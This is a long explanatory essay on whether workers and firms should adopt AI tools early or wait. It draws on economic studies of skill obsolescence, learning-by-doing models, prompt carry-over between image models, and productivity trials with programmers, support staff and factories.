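The Flash freelancers and the architects are single cases, but Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, looked for a general pattern in US workers' earnings from 1981 to 2016. They used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, then compared the task descriptions with the text of major patents. A patent that resembled an occupation's routine tasks counted as labour-saving for that occupation, and one that resembled its non-routine tasks counted as labour-augmenting. The same invention could be both, such as a method of copying DNA that was labour-augmenting for biochemists but labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

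Kogan and colleagues first looked at whole groups of workers in the same occupation and industry. They compared groups at the 90th percentile of exposure to a technology with groups that had middling exposure. Greater exposure to labour-saving technology reduced a group's total pay by 4.6% over the next decade. Greater exposure to labour-augmenting technology raised it by 9.1%, almost entirely because employers hired more people.

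The researchers then used Social Security records to follow individuals across jobs and occupations. Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers whatever their age, education or previous pay. More than half of the average loss came from exposed workers being more likely to move to another employer with a large drop in earnings. These workers seem to have lost earnings because demand for their work fell, and learning the latest tool might not have protected them.

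Labour-augmenting technology raised the earnings of people entering the exposed occupations but slightly reduced those of people already there. The losses were concentrated among older workers and those who earned more than colleagues in similar jobs. Kogan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that skills tied to the previous technology had become obsolete, because the best-paid people probably had the most of those skills.

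The result suggests that a tool can help an occupation without helping everyone in it. However, the data don't record who learned to use each technology. Some of the incumbents who lost money may have adopted it early and still done badly, so the result can't show that early learning would have prevented the loss. The dates are also approximate, since the researchers knew when a patent was issued but not when employers began using the invention. To try to rule out that inventors were responding to existing trends in the labour market, they predicted new patents from older inventions in other fields, and got similar results at the level of whole groups.

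Other workers recovered badly because many of their skills were useful to only one employer. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* examined older Americans who lost their jobs because of technological change in the 1990s. Before losing their jobs, they had earned more than other displaced workers, partly because they had skills specific to their firms. When new technology made those skills less valuable, the firms no longer found it profitable to keep these workers, who took larger pay cuts afterwards. The nearest equivalent with AI is probably expertise in a system that one company has built for itself, since workers can use their knowledge of ChatGPT in their next job.

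Age may matter mainly because it determines how long a new skill will be useful. In a 2003 study of older workers' computer use, the economist Leora Friedberg concluded that approaching retirement explained their lower use better than age itself. Computer users also tended to retire later. A 60-year-old who plans to work for another eight years may therefore have good reason to learn a new tool, even if a colleague of the same age who is about to retire does not.

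### What organisations forget

A firm can lose know-how even if its technology stays the same. During the Second World War, US shipyards built thousands of Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design, and each ship took less labour as the yards gained experience. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that this experience faded by about 25% a month, so only about 3% of it would be left after a year.

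Peter Thompson reexamined the shipyards in 2007 and concluded that they had forgotten much more slowly. Such disputes are hard to settle because anything that temporarily raises the labour needed per ship, such as a design change or an influx of untrained recruits, can look like forgetting. The economist Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner also supports a slower rate, implying that the company lost about 39% of its production experience a year, a half-life of 1.4 years. Experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another.

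These figures combine individual forgetting with staff turnover, and neither has much to do with how fast technology improves. They are relevant to a firm that runs a successful AI pilot and then waits a year before doing more. The six accountants in the trial may get out of practice or find other jobs, and the firm would then have paid for knowledge it no longer has. Written instructions and saved test questions would preserve some of that knowledge. A shipyard depended on thousands of people coordinating physical work, so its rate of forgetting is a poor guide to a small office's.

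Argote and colleagues also found some support for waiting. Shipyards that started later were more productive from the beginning, which suggests they had learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard was in production, though, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards were learning.

James Bessen found that weavers in the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, in the 1840s needed months of practice to become fully productive. The mills could recover the cost of this training because a power loom stayed in use for years. If an AI tool needed as much practice but were replaced after a year, workers would spend much of that year learning it.

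### The "half-life of skills"

Articles for managers often state that skills have a half-life of about five years, or two and a half years in technical fields. Such a figure means little unless readers know which skills it covers and what fell by half. The estimates above differ widely depending on what the researchers measured.

| What was measured | Change | Implied half-life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
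| Number of Flash jobs on a freelance site | Down more than 80% in 5 years | Just over 2 years at most | Horton and Tambe |
| Extra pay of other graduates in computing and engineering jobs | 40% to 20% in about 10 years | About 10 years | Deming and Noray |
| Extra pay for fast-changing degrees, without education graduates | 52% to 16% in 26 years | 15 years | Deming and Noray |
| Extra pay for fast-changing degrees, all graduates | 30% to 20% in 26 years | 44 years | Deming and Noray |
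| Hourly pay of Flash freelancers | No measurable fall | None | Horton and Tambe |

A half-life of two and a half years is plausible for the number of jobs that require a product that is becoming obsolete, but far too short for the pay advantage of a technical degree. At that rate, an advantage of 52% at age 24 would fall to 13% by age 29, whereas in Deming and Noray's data it was still 16% at age 50.

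Their job advertisements also provide a rough test of the five-year figure. They classed a skill as old if it was common in 2007 and had become at most a fifth as frequent by 2019. A skill whose frequency halved every five years would just qualify, falling to 19% of its original level over those 12 years. The average advertisement in the data listed about nine skills, but only about 16% of computing and mathematics advertisements in 2007 mentioned even one old skill. Even in this fastest-changing field, most of the skills employers asked for lasted longer than the five-year figure implies. Some were very general, such as problem-solving, which is one reason an average across skills is of little help to a payroll clerk deciding whether to spend 30 hours on a particular AI product.

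## Whether practice with one tool helps with the next

The payroll clerk risks less than the full 30 hours if some of what they learn still helps with the next product. The carry-over share, τ, is the fraction of the next tool's learning time that someone saves by having learned the present one. If a beginner would need 30 hours to learn the next product and the clerk needs only 12, the clerk saves 18 hours, so τ is 18/30, or 0.6.

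A moderate carry-over share can make starting early better than waiting. In an earlier example, a clerk who learned two successive tools at 80 hours each ended up 20 hours worse off than one who waited for the second tool, because practice with the first didn't help with the second. If the carry-over share τ is 0.5, the early starter learns the second tool in 40 hours and ends up 20 hours better off. The hours saved also depend on how long the next tool takes to learn. If a beginner can learn it in an hour, a τ of 0.6 saves 36 minutes.

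### Why an expert may stay put while a novice moves on

Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996) models a person who can either keep improving with a familiar tool or switch to a better one and lose some skill. Their earlier working paper, *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994), gives the mathematics at length.

Each tool has an ideal setting that the user does not know. With a chatbot, it might be the right amount of detail to put in a request. The user chooses a setting, sees how far off it was, and chooses a better one next time. The ideal varies at random from job to job, so one job reveals only part of the answer. Average output with tool number *n* is

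γ^(*n*−1) · (1 − *x* − *s*).

Here γ is how many times as productive each tool is as the one before, if people know both equally well. The variance of the user's estimate of the ideal setting is *x*, and *s* is the random variation that practice cannot remove. One period of use reduces *x* to *s* · *x*/(*s* + *x*). Output therefore rises with practice up to a limit, beyond which growth requires a better tool.

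Moving to the next tool changes the user's uncertainty from *x* to α*x* + *e*, where *e* is the extra uncertainty that comes with an unfamiliar tool. If two people's uncertainty differs by 0.20 on one tool and α is 0.5, it differs by 0.10 on the next. So α is the share of an expert's lead that carries over to the next tool. It plays the same role for knowledge as τ does for learning costs.

This example uses γ = 1.5, *s* = 0.3, α = 0.5 and *e* = 0.25, which are values from a simulation in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Karp and Lee, 2000). An expert's uncertainty about the first tool is 0.05 and a novice's is 0.30. Output is scaled so that perfect use of the first tool would score 100 without random variation.

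In the first month, the expert would produce 65 with the old tool and about 64 with the next one, so the expert keeps the old tool. The novice would produce 40 with the old tool and 45 with the next one, so the novice switches. If a better tool comes out each month and both always use the tool that gives them the most output that month, the novice soon overtakes the expert.

| Month | Expert, still on the first tool | Novice, on a new tool every month |
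|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 45 |
| 2 | 66 | 82 |
| 3 | 66 | 125 |

The expert can never produce more than 70 with the first tool. The novice never masters any tool, but each one is so much better than the last that this hardly matters.

Novices gain more than experts from switching if α times γ is less than 1, as it is here. If the product is greater than 1, experts gain more, because enough of their lead survives and the better tool magnifies it. In an example by Jovanovic and Nyarko, where α is 0.75 and γ is 1.54, the user switches tools every two periods indefinitely. With other values, users switch every period or never.

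The expert in the table falls behind only because they consider just the current month's output. An expert who accepted the small loss in month one would produce 85 in month two instead of 66. Karp and Lee proved that novices never overtake experts who care enough about future output. In the table, nobody can skip a tool either. If skipping were allowed, the expert could raise month-two output from 66 to 71 by jumping straight to the third tool. Skipping does lose more skill. Jovanovic and Nyarko write, "the bigger the leap, the bigger the loss". The practical danger for a worker with a polished routine in an old AI product is judging a new one by its first few days.

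The model also assumes that people learn a tool only by using it. In *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (1995), Jovanovic and Nyarko acknowledge that manuals can explain some features of a technology, while users must work out others in their own circumstances. They fitted the model to 12 real learning processes and found that activities with larger total gains from practice also tended to take longer to learn. Surgeons were still improving at one operation after performing it hundreds of times. If most of what early users know about a chatbot fits on one page, latecomers can learn it by reading, and an early start gives a lasting lead only in the skills that nobody can write down.

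### Skills that belong to one generation

In Chari and Hopenhayn's 1991 model of "vintage" skills, workers' expertise is useful only with the generation of technology they learned it on, so τ is zero. Each new generation is better than the last for people with the same level of skill. Old technologies still stay in use because their experienced users would be beginners again if they switched. Roche (2007), in *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress*, groups this paper with others that link the slow spread of technologies to the time people need to learn them.

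In the vintage model, missing five generations of a tool leaves a person no worse prepared for the newest than missing one. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the newest tool usually becomes harder to understand the further a person falls behind. The difference matters to anyone who plans to skip several AI products and start later. Chatbots that accept ordinary sentences seem closer to the vintage model, since a beginner does not need experience with the previous version. Directing a team of agents may be closer to Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, if people need experience with one agent first. These comparisons are guesses, since neither model is about AI.

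### Four ways to deal with a series of new tools

*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) combines this kind of learning with the option to wait. Firms in its model don't know when the next innovation will arrive or how profitable it will be, but adopting the current one helps them benefit from later ones. A firm's best strategy may be to adopt every innovation, to skip one and adopt a later one, to buy one and keep it, or to wait for something newer and then buy the older version at a discount.

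Suppose the accountancy firm can install today's tool for 50 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars), and the tool will be worth 100 from next year on. A newer tool arrives in a year and costs 80 to install, or 40 for a firm that already uses today's, so τ is 0.5. By then, the cost of installing today's tool has fallen to 20. The table shows what each strategy gains, ignoring interest.

| First-year earnings of today's tool | Value of the newer tool | Adopt both | Skip today's, take the newer | Buy today's now and keep it | Buy today's a year late |
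|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 150 | 120 | 90 | 80 |
| 5 | 200 | 115 | 120 | 55 | 80 |
| 40 | 120 | 70 | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| 5 | 120 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 80 |

A firm should adopt both tools if today's tool earns a lot right away and the newer one is a large improvement. If the improvement is as large but today's tool earns little in the meantime, the firm should skip today's tool. It should buy today's tool and keep it if that tool earns well now and the newer one isn't worth the cost of switching. If the firm would earn little from today's tool this year and gain little from the newer one, it should wait for the discount.

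The carry-over share can change which choice is best. If it were 0.75 in the second row, a firm that knew today's tool could install the newer one for 20 instead of 40. Adopting both would then gain 135, which is more than skipping would gain.

Now suppose the firm must decide today and thinks the newer tool is equally likely to be worth 200 or 120. Starting now is better than waiting if today's tool earns more than 20 in its first year. If τ were zero, today's tool would have to earn more than 40. Waiting keeps the firm's choice open, but so does starting, because the firm can then upgrade cheaply if the newer tool turns out well.

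Late adopters of AI usually get last year's capability at a lower price from a newer model, because the developer may have withdrawn the old one.

### What happened to old prompts on a better model

The closest thing to a measurement of τ for AI comes from a December 2023 experiment on image generators, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). Participants each saw a picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing prompts, making at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,893 people in the analysis to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to the newer DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without participants' knowledge.

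Software scored how closely each image matched the original. People with DALL-E 3 did better than those with DALL-E 2 by 0.19 standard deviations, a modest difference. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues submitted the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from DALL-E 3 users writing different prompts, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts gave no measurable benefit when the researchers submitted them to DALL-E 2.

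Someone who upgraded but kept using saved prompts would therefore have missed about half the gain. But the participants, none of them experts, wrote the better prompts in a single session that typically lasted 22 minutes. Jahani and colleagues found no clear sign that skilled users gained more from changing their prompts than unskilled users did. Automatic rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often by adding details the user did not want.

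These results suggest that the exact wording of a prompt carries over poorly and that people can replace it quickly. They don't give a value for τ, because nobody in the experiment practised on DALL-E 2 and then moved to DALL-E 3. Practice on the old model might have taught people to look closely at the picture and describe it precisely, which would have helped with both models. It might also have left them in the habit of writing prompts that were too short. The experiment covered one change of model and one kind of task, and its estimate of the part due to new prompts is imprecise.

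### Experienced users and new users

Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, in conversations from one week in February. The long-standing users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was three points among conversations about the same narrow task, and four when the comparison also accounted for country, model and type of use. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the measure does not show whether anyone used the result.

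If practice explains that gap, some of what the long-standing users learned on older models probably carried over to newer ones. They had signed up by early August 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. But they had also had three months to relearn what had changed.

The more serious difficulty is that early users differ from later ones. People who signed up first may be more technical, and those who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 60%. The average is 65%. If the weaker half quits within six months, the average rises to 70%, so old users would outperform new ones by five points even if nobody had learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Comparing people on the same task removes some of the differences between early and late users, but it doesn't account for the people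 who quit.

*Your Users Learned Your AI Feature in the First Week* (AI Guild Blue, 2026) reports the opposite result. It describes two large studies of usage logs, which found that people do not get better at an AI feature with practice. They form habits in their first few sessions and then explore less and less. The article is a consultancy's second-hand summary, so it deserves less weight than the data it describes. Both findings could be true if the gap in Anthropic's data comes mostly from who signed up and who stayed.

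Experiments that give AI to randomly chosen people avoid part of the problem. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. AI raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and it generally helped apprentices with above-median AI literacy more. Anand and Idan (2026) ran another randomized experiment, described in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without a chatbot. Those who were best at getting useful answers, filtering them and verifying them gained the most, while those who were worst at this gained little or did worse with the chatbot.

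Skill with AI therefore seems to matter, but neither experiment assigned it at random. People with high AI literacy may also be more curious or careful, and they may have learned the skill in an afternoon or over two years.

### How quickly latecomers could catch up

To measure directly how late adopters catch up, researchers would have to give one randomly chosen group of workers an AI tool now and another group nothing for a year, then move both to a newer tool and track how long the gap between them lasted. None of these studies did that, but some give clues about particular skills.

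The image experiment suggests that people can learn to write prompts for a new model in minutes. When Anand and Idan gave participants concept maps of the subject, the participants' results became less unequal, which suggests that a firm could narrow the gap for latecomers by giving them a standard way of working.

The way people delegate seems to change much more slowly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development*, a news report on another Anthropic study, describes how people supervise the coding agent Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

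At three sessions per working day, 750 sessions take about a year, but a latecomer may not need that long to learn to delegate well. The heaviest users are an unusual group, and letting an agent act alone more often is not always wise. A latecomer might reach the same point sooner with a more reliable agent, or by copying a colleague's rules about when to intervene.

### Which AI skills are likely to carry over

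No study provides a carry-over share for each skill, so the ratings below are rough.

| Skill | Likely carry-over | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt wording | Low | Experiments |
| Habits suited to one product's interface | Low | Usage data and judgement |
| Choosing suitable tasks | Medium | Mostly judgement |
| Delegating | Medium to high | Mostly judgement |
| Checking output | High | Mostly judgement |
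| Knowledge of the field | High | Usage data on coding, judgement elsewhere |

The low rating for wording is based on the image experiment and the tests of prompting tricks that stopped working. For interface habits, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which compared how people do the same work in different products. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt. People delegated more in Claude Code even when the underlying model was the same. A worker used to guiding a chatbot message by message may have to change that habit when moving to an agent. However, the two products may attract different people, and Anthropic did not follow individuals from one to the other.

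Only some of what people learn about which tasks to give an AI tool stays useful when the tool changes. A bookkeeper may learn that a chatbot makes mistakes when adding long columns of figures. The next model may not make those mistakes, and a bookkeeper who still expects them will do work by hand that the tool could do. But the habit of testing a tool on a few jobs with known answers before trusting it remains useful.

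Skill at delegating should carry over well for similar reasons. Someone who can explain what a finished job looks like, supply the right documents and decide when to step in can do the same with any agent, or with a junior colleague. The rating is not simply "high" because the right amount of supervision changes with the agent's reliability.

Checking output is useful with any tool that can make mistakes, but people don't necessarily learn to do it by using one. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations with Claude. The Decoder reported that users refined their results over several messages in 85.7% of the conversations, but checked less when Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app. They may have tested the work where Anthropic could not see it. A better tool also makes errors harder to find, so a clerk who learned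 to look for obvious mistakes may later need a different method.

The evidence is strongest for knowledge of the field. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users who seemed intermediate or better. Verified success required hard evidence, such as the code passing its tests. These figures compare sessions of similar type and value in the same month.

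Success depended on knowledge of the task, and a background in programming made little difference. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers' success rate. In one of the report's examples, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert because they know exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce. Such knowledge does not depend on which AI product writes the program.

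The measure may exaggerate the effect, because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. A user may have looked like a novice because the session went badly. Anand and Idan found that prior knowledge did not predict who gained from AI. Their participants were studying a subject, while the Claude Code users were trying to get a job done, so knowledge may help more with directing work than with learning.

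Using AI for a task may teach people little about the work itself. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 573 consultants, some of whom were given ChatGPT and training in using it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those consultants did better on the tasks than the ones without it, but there was no evidence that they could answer technical questions better once ChatGPT was gone. A payroll clerk could therefore spend 30 hours getting good results from an AI product and learn almost nothing more about payroll, which is the knowledge most likely to help with the next product.

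## What AI use gains now, and whether the gains last

An AI product may help a clerk finish the payroll sooner even if the clerk learns nothing about payroll from it. A clerk who waits to adopt it gives up that time, and how much depends on how long the gain lasts. Suppose the product saves 10 hours in its first month. If it keeps saving 10 hours every month, a clerk who waits a year loses 120 hours. If the saving halves each month because the clerk uses the product less and less, the clerk loses only about 20. Waiting could even save time if the product would have left mistakes in the records that took weeks to correct. But if the clerk would have learned better methods from the product, part of the gain would have continued even after the employer cancelled the subscription.

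A trial of a few weeks can't distinguish these cases. The most useful studies follow people for months, or take the AI away and measure what they can still do.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses data on 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The company gave some of them an assistant that read each conversation and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Training places and licences were limited, so staff got access at different times. The researchers compared changes in output between staff who had access and staff who did not yet have it.

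The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15%, from an average of about two. Most of this gain appeared in the first month. The gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady, although the researchers had little data beyond five months. Customers were about as satisfied as before. A small randomised pilot, in which 22 workers had the assistant, gave similar results.

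With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of staff solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their work slipped slightly. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience and no assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers. In jobs like these, a new recruit would lose a lot by waiting to adopt AI, while a veteran might lose almost nothing.

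The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see what staff had learned from it. In September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system and left almost every chat without suggestions. During outages, workers who had had access to the assistant for a month handled chats hardly any faster than before they received it, but after three months they were clearly faster, even without suggestions. The improvement was large among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start and absent among those who had mostly ignored them.

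These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare and did not occur at random. They also imply that chats became 15% to 25% shorter during outages, compared with 10% to 15% when the assistant was working. Staff are unlikely to have done better without help, so the chats during outages probably differed in some way.

The system is also old. The company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT, so the 15% figure is not an estimate of what today's tools can do. The study is better evidence that a gain from one tool can last for months. It also provides a small test of waiting, because staff who got access later started with a more recently updated version. They gained about as much in their first month as staff who had started earlier.

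### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, AI tools made one group of experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models from Anthropic. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

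METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

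Over about a year, avoiding AI seems to have gone from saving the original developers time to losing them time. On a task that took 100 hours without AI, using it would have added 19 hours in the first trial and saved 18 in the second. Better tools probably explain part of this change, but the developers had also had more practice and may have chosen different tasks. They seemed to gain more than the new recruits, as one would expect if practice mattered, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to establish a difference.

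People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because AI encourages people to do things that were not worth doing before. A clerk who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of three hours works 18 times as fast but adds little value if nobody needed the chart.

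On one of the survey's measures, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If these estimates are right, each year of waiting would forgo more value than the last. But the developers in the first trial had misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

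### When the speed fades and the defects stay

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. Files in the adopting projects showed when somebody had set up Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and the study followed these projects for at least six months afterward.

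In the first month, the projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The increase had disappeared after two months, but the effects on quality lasted. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%.

He and colleagues found evidence across the projects that complicated code slows down later work. But they calculated that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, far more than they did. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the editor. In months when people were still adjusting Cursor's settings, output remained higher. This suggests that the gain faded more because people stopped using Cursor than because of the tool itself, although people who were doing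 well with it would also have been more likely to keep using it.

Some of the extra warnings came from having more code. After accounting for the projects' size and pace, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably lacked the systematic checks of a large company. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. An accountancy firm could have similar trouble with spreadsheets that AI builds in an afternoon but nobody in the office can follow a year later.

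More recent data suggest that individual gains can last. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster.

These growth rates do not show whether the teams were better off. Suppose a developer writes code for 25 hours a week and reviews it for two. Writing 20% more code is worth five hours, and an 80% rise in review time adds 1.6 hours of work, leaving a net gain of 3.4 hours. A single incident that shuts down a client's payroll could outweigh that gain. Without a randomised comparison, the records also can't show how much of either change was due to AI.

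### After the AI is taken away

The support staff seemed to keep some of their gain during AI outages, but the consultants in the previous section's trial showed no sign of having learned the technical material. In two later experiments, people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had never had it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, which Anthropic, where Tamkin works, equates to nearly two letter grades. That group was also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent more than 30% of the available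 time writing questions to the assistant.

Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. Those who handed it all the coding took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or had it explain the code, took 22 to 24 minutes, only slightly longer, and scored between 65% and 86%. But the researchers divided about 26 people into six patterns, so each average rests on a handful of developers, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

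Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect with simple arithmetic. Participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had help from GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, while the group without it solved 74%. The AI users also skipped nearly twice as many.

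Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, first tested everyone without AI. The gap shrank, to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The results varied with how people said they had used the AI.

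| Use of AI in the second experiment | Later problems solved without AI | Later problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Available but not used | 89% | 7% |
| Not available | 77% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and that choice may reflect how much effort they were willing to make. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so the results can't show that months of using AI would make an accountant worse at arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice reduced high-school students' later performance without it. A version designed to tutor the students instead of simply giving them answers avoided part of the harm.

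The support staff who followed the AI most closely learned the most. This differs from these results probably in part because they were learning a different kind of skill. People can learn to write good replies to upset customers by copying, especially when the customer's reaction shows within seconds whether a reply worked. Learning to find faults in a program takes practice, which people miss when they ask for the solution. The support staff also had months to learn, and the measure was how quickly they finished a chat, which doesn't prove that they understood the software better.

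Relying on AI therefore has a drawback that an early adopter may not notice while the tool is working. It is minor for a clerk who only needs the finished letter, but more serious for a trainee who will later have to find mistakes in AI-prepared accounts. Waiting would avoid the problem, but asking the AI to explain its answers might also avoid it.

### Why a firm can lose output first

A firm that reorganises its work around AI may lose output at first, even if every employee gains from the tool. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips after firms begin to use a major new technology, then rises above its starting point.

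Suppose four of the accountancy firm's 40 accountants spend a year tidying files and rewriting procedures for AI. The firm does the client work of 36 people instead of 40, so its output per worker falls by 10%. From the second year, the four return to client work, and the preparations let all 40 accountants do 15% more than before, or the work of 46.

In this explanation, the J shape comes largely from what official statistics leave out. They count the client work and the hours but usually not the tidy files and new procedures, which the firm also produced. If statisticians valued those at four accountants' work, first-year output would be 40 and the dip would disappear. They would also treat part of the later gain as a return on that investment, so the rise in productivity would look smaller.

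The firm has still given up four person-years of client work. It then gains six person-years of work each year, so it recovers the loss eight months into the second year. If the firm had to start the preparations again for a new tool after six months of use, it would have recovered only three of the four person-years.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve in US factories, using surveys they had designed with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. The AI was mostly older industrial technology, such as cameras that find defects, and only 22.8% of plants used any in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

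McElheran and colleagues measured total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower productivity. A second method, intended to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with AI skills, and the researchers warn against treating it as typical.

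Early AI users did better later. Between 2017 and 2021, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker among younger plants. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only businesses that survived, which makes early adoption look safer than it was. The researchers also didn't know exactly what year each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the dip lasts.

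The losses in these factories were real, not just gaps in the statistics. Plants that used AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most productivity, about half of it because they abandoned management practices that had worked well. An accountancy firm might do the same if it dropped its second check on every tax return because the software seemed reliable.

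The dip is a reason to delay only if it would be smaller later. A firm that waits two years may be able to copy procedures that others have worked out, or buy a tool that fits its existing ones. But if the dip comes from tidying its own files and retraining its own staff, waiting only postpones the dip and the gains that follow.

### What executives report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's output per worker over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment, according to NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The average productivity gain across all firms was 0.29%. If the gain was exactly zero at 89% of firms, the remaining 11% gained about 2.6% on average.

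These small numbers are consistent with the trials, because most people use AI so little. American employees in the same project used it for about 1.8 hours a week. If it raised their output during that time by 15%, as it did for the support staff, they would save about 16 minutes, or 0.7% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled their output while they were using it, they would save only 1.8 hours, or 4.5%.

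Executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7%. US executives forecast a 2.3% rise in productivity, while US employees forecast 0.9%. The answers about the past deserve more weight than the forecasts, but they are also estimates by senior managers, who may not notice when staff save a few minutes on a task.

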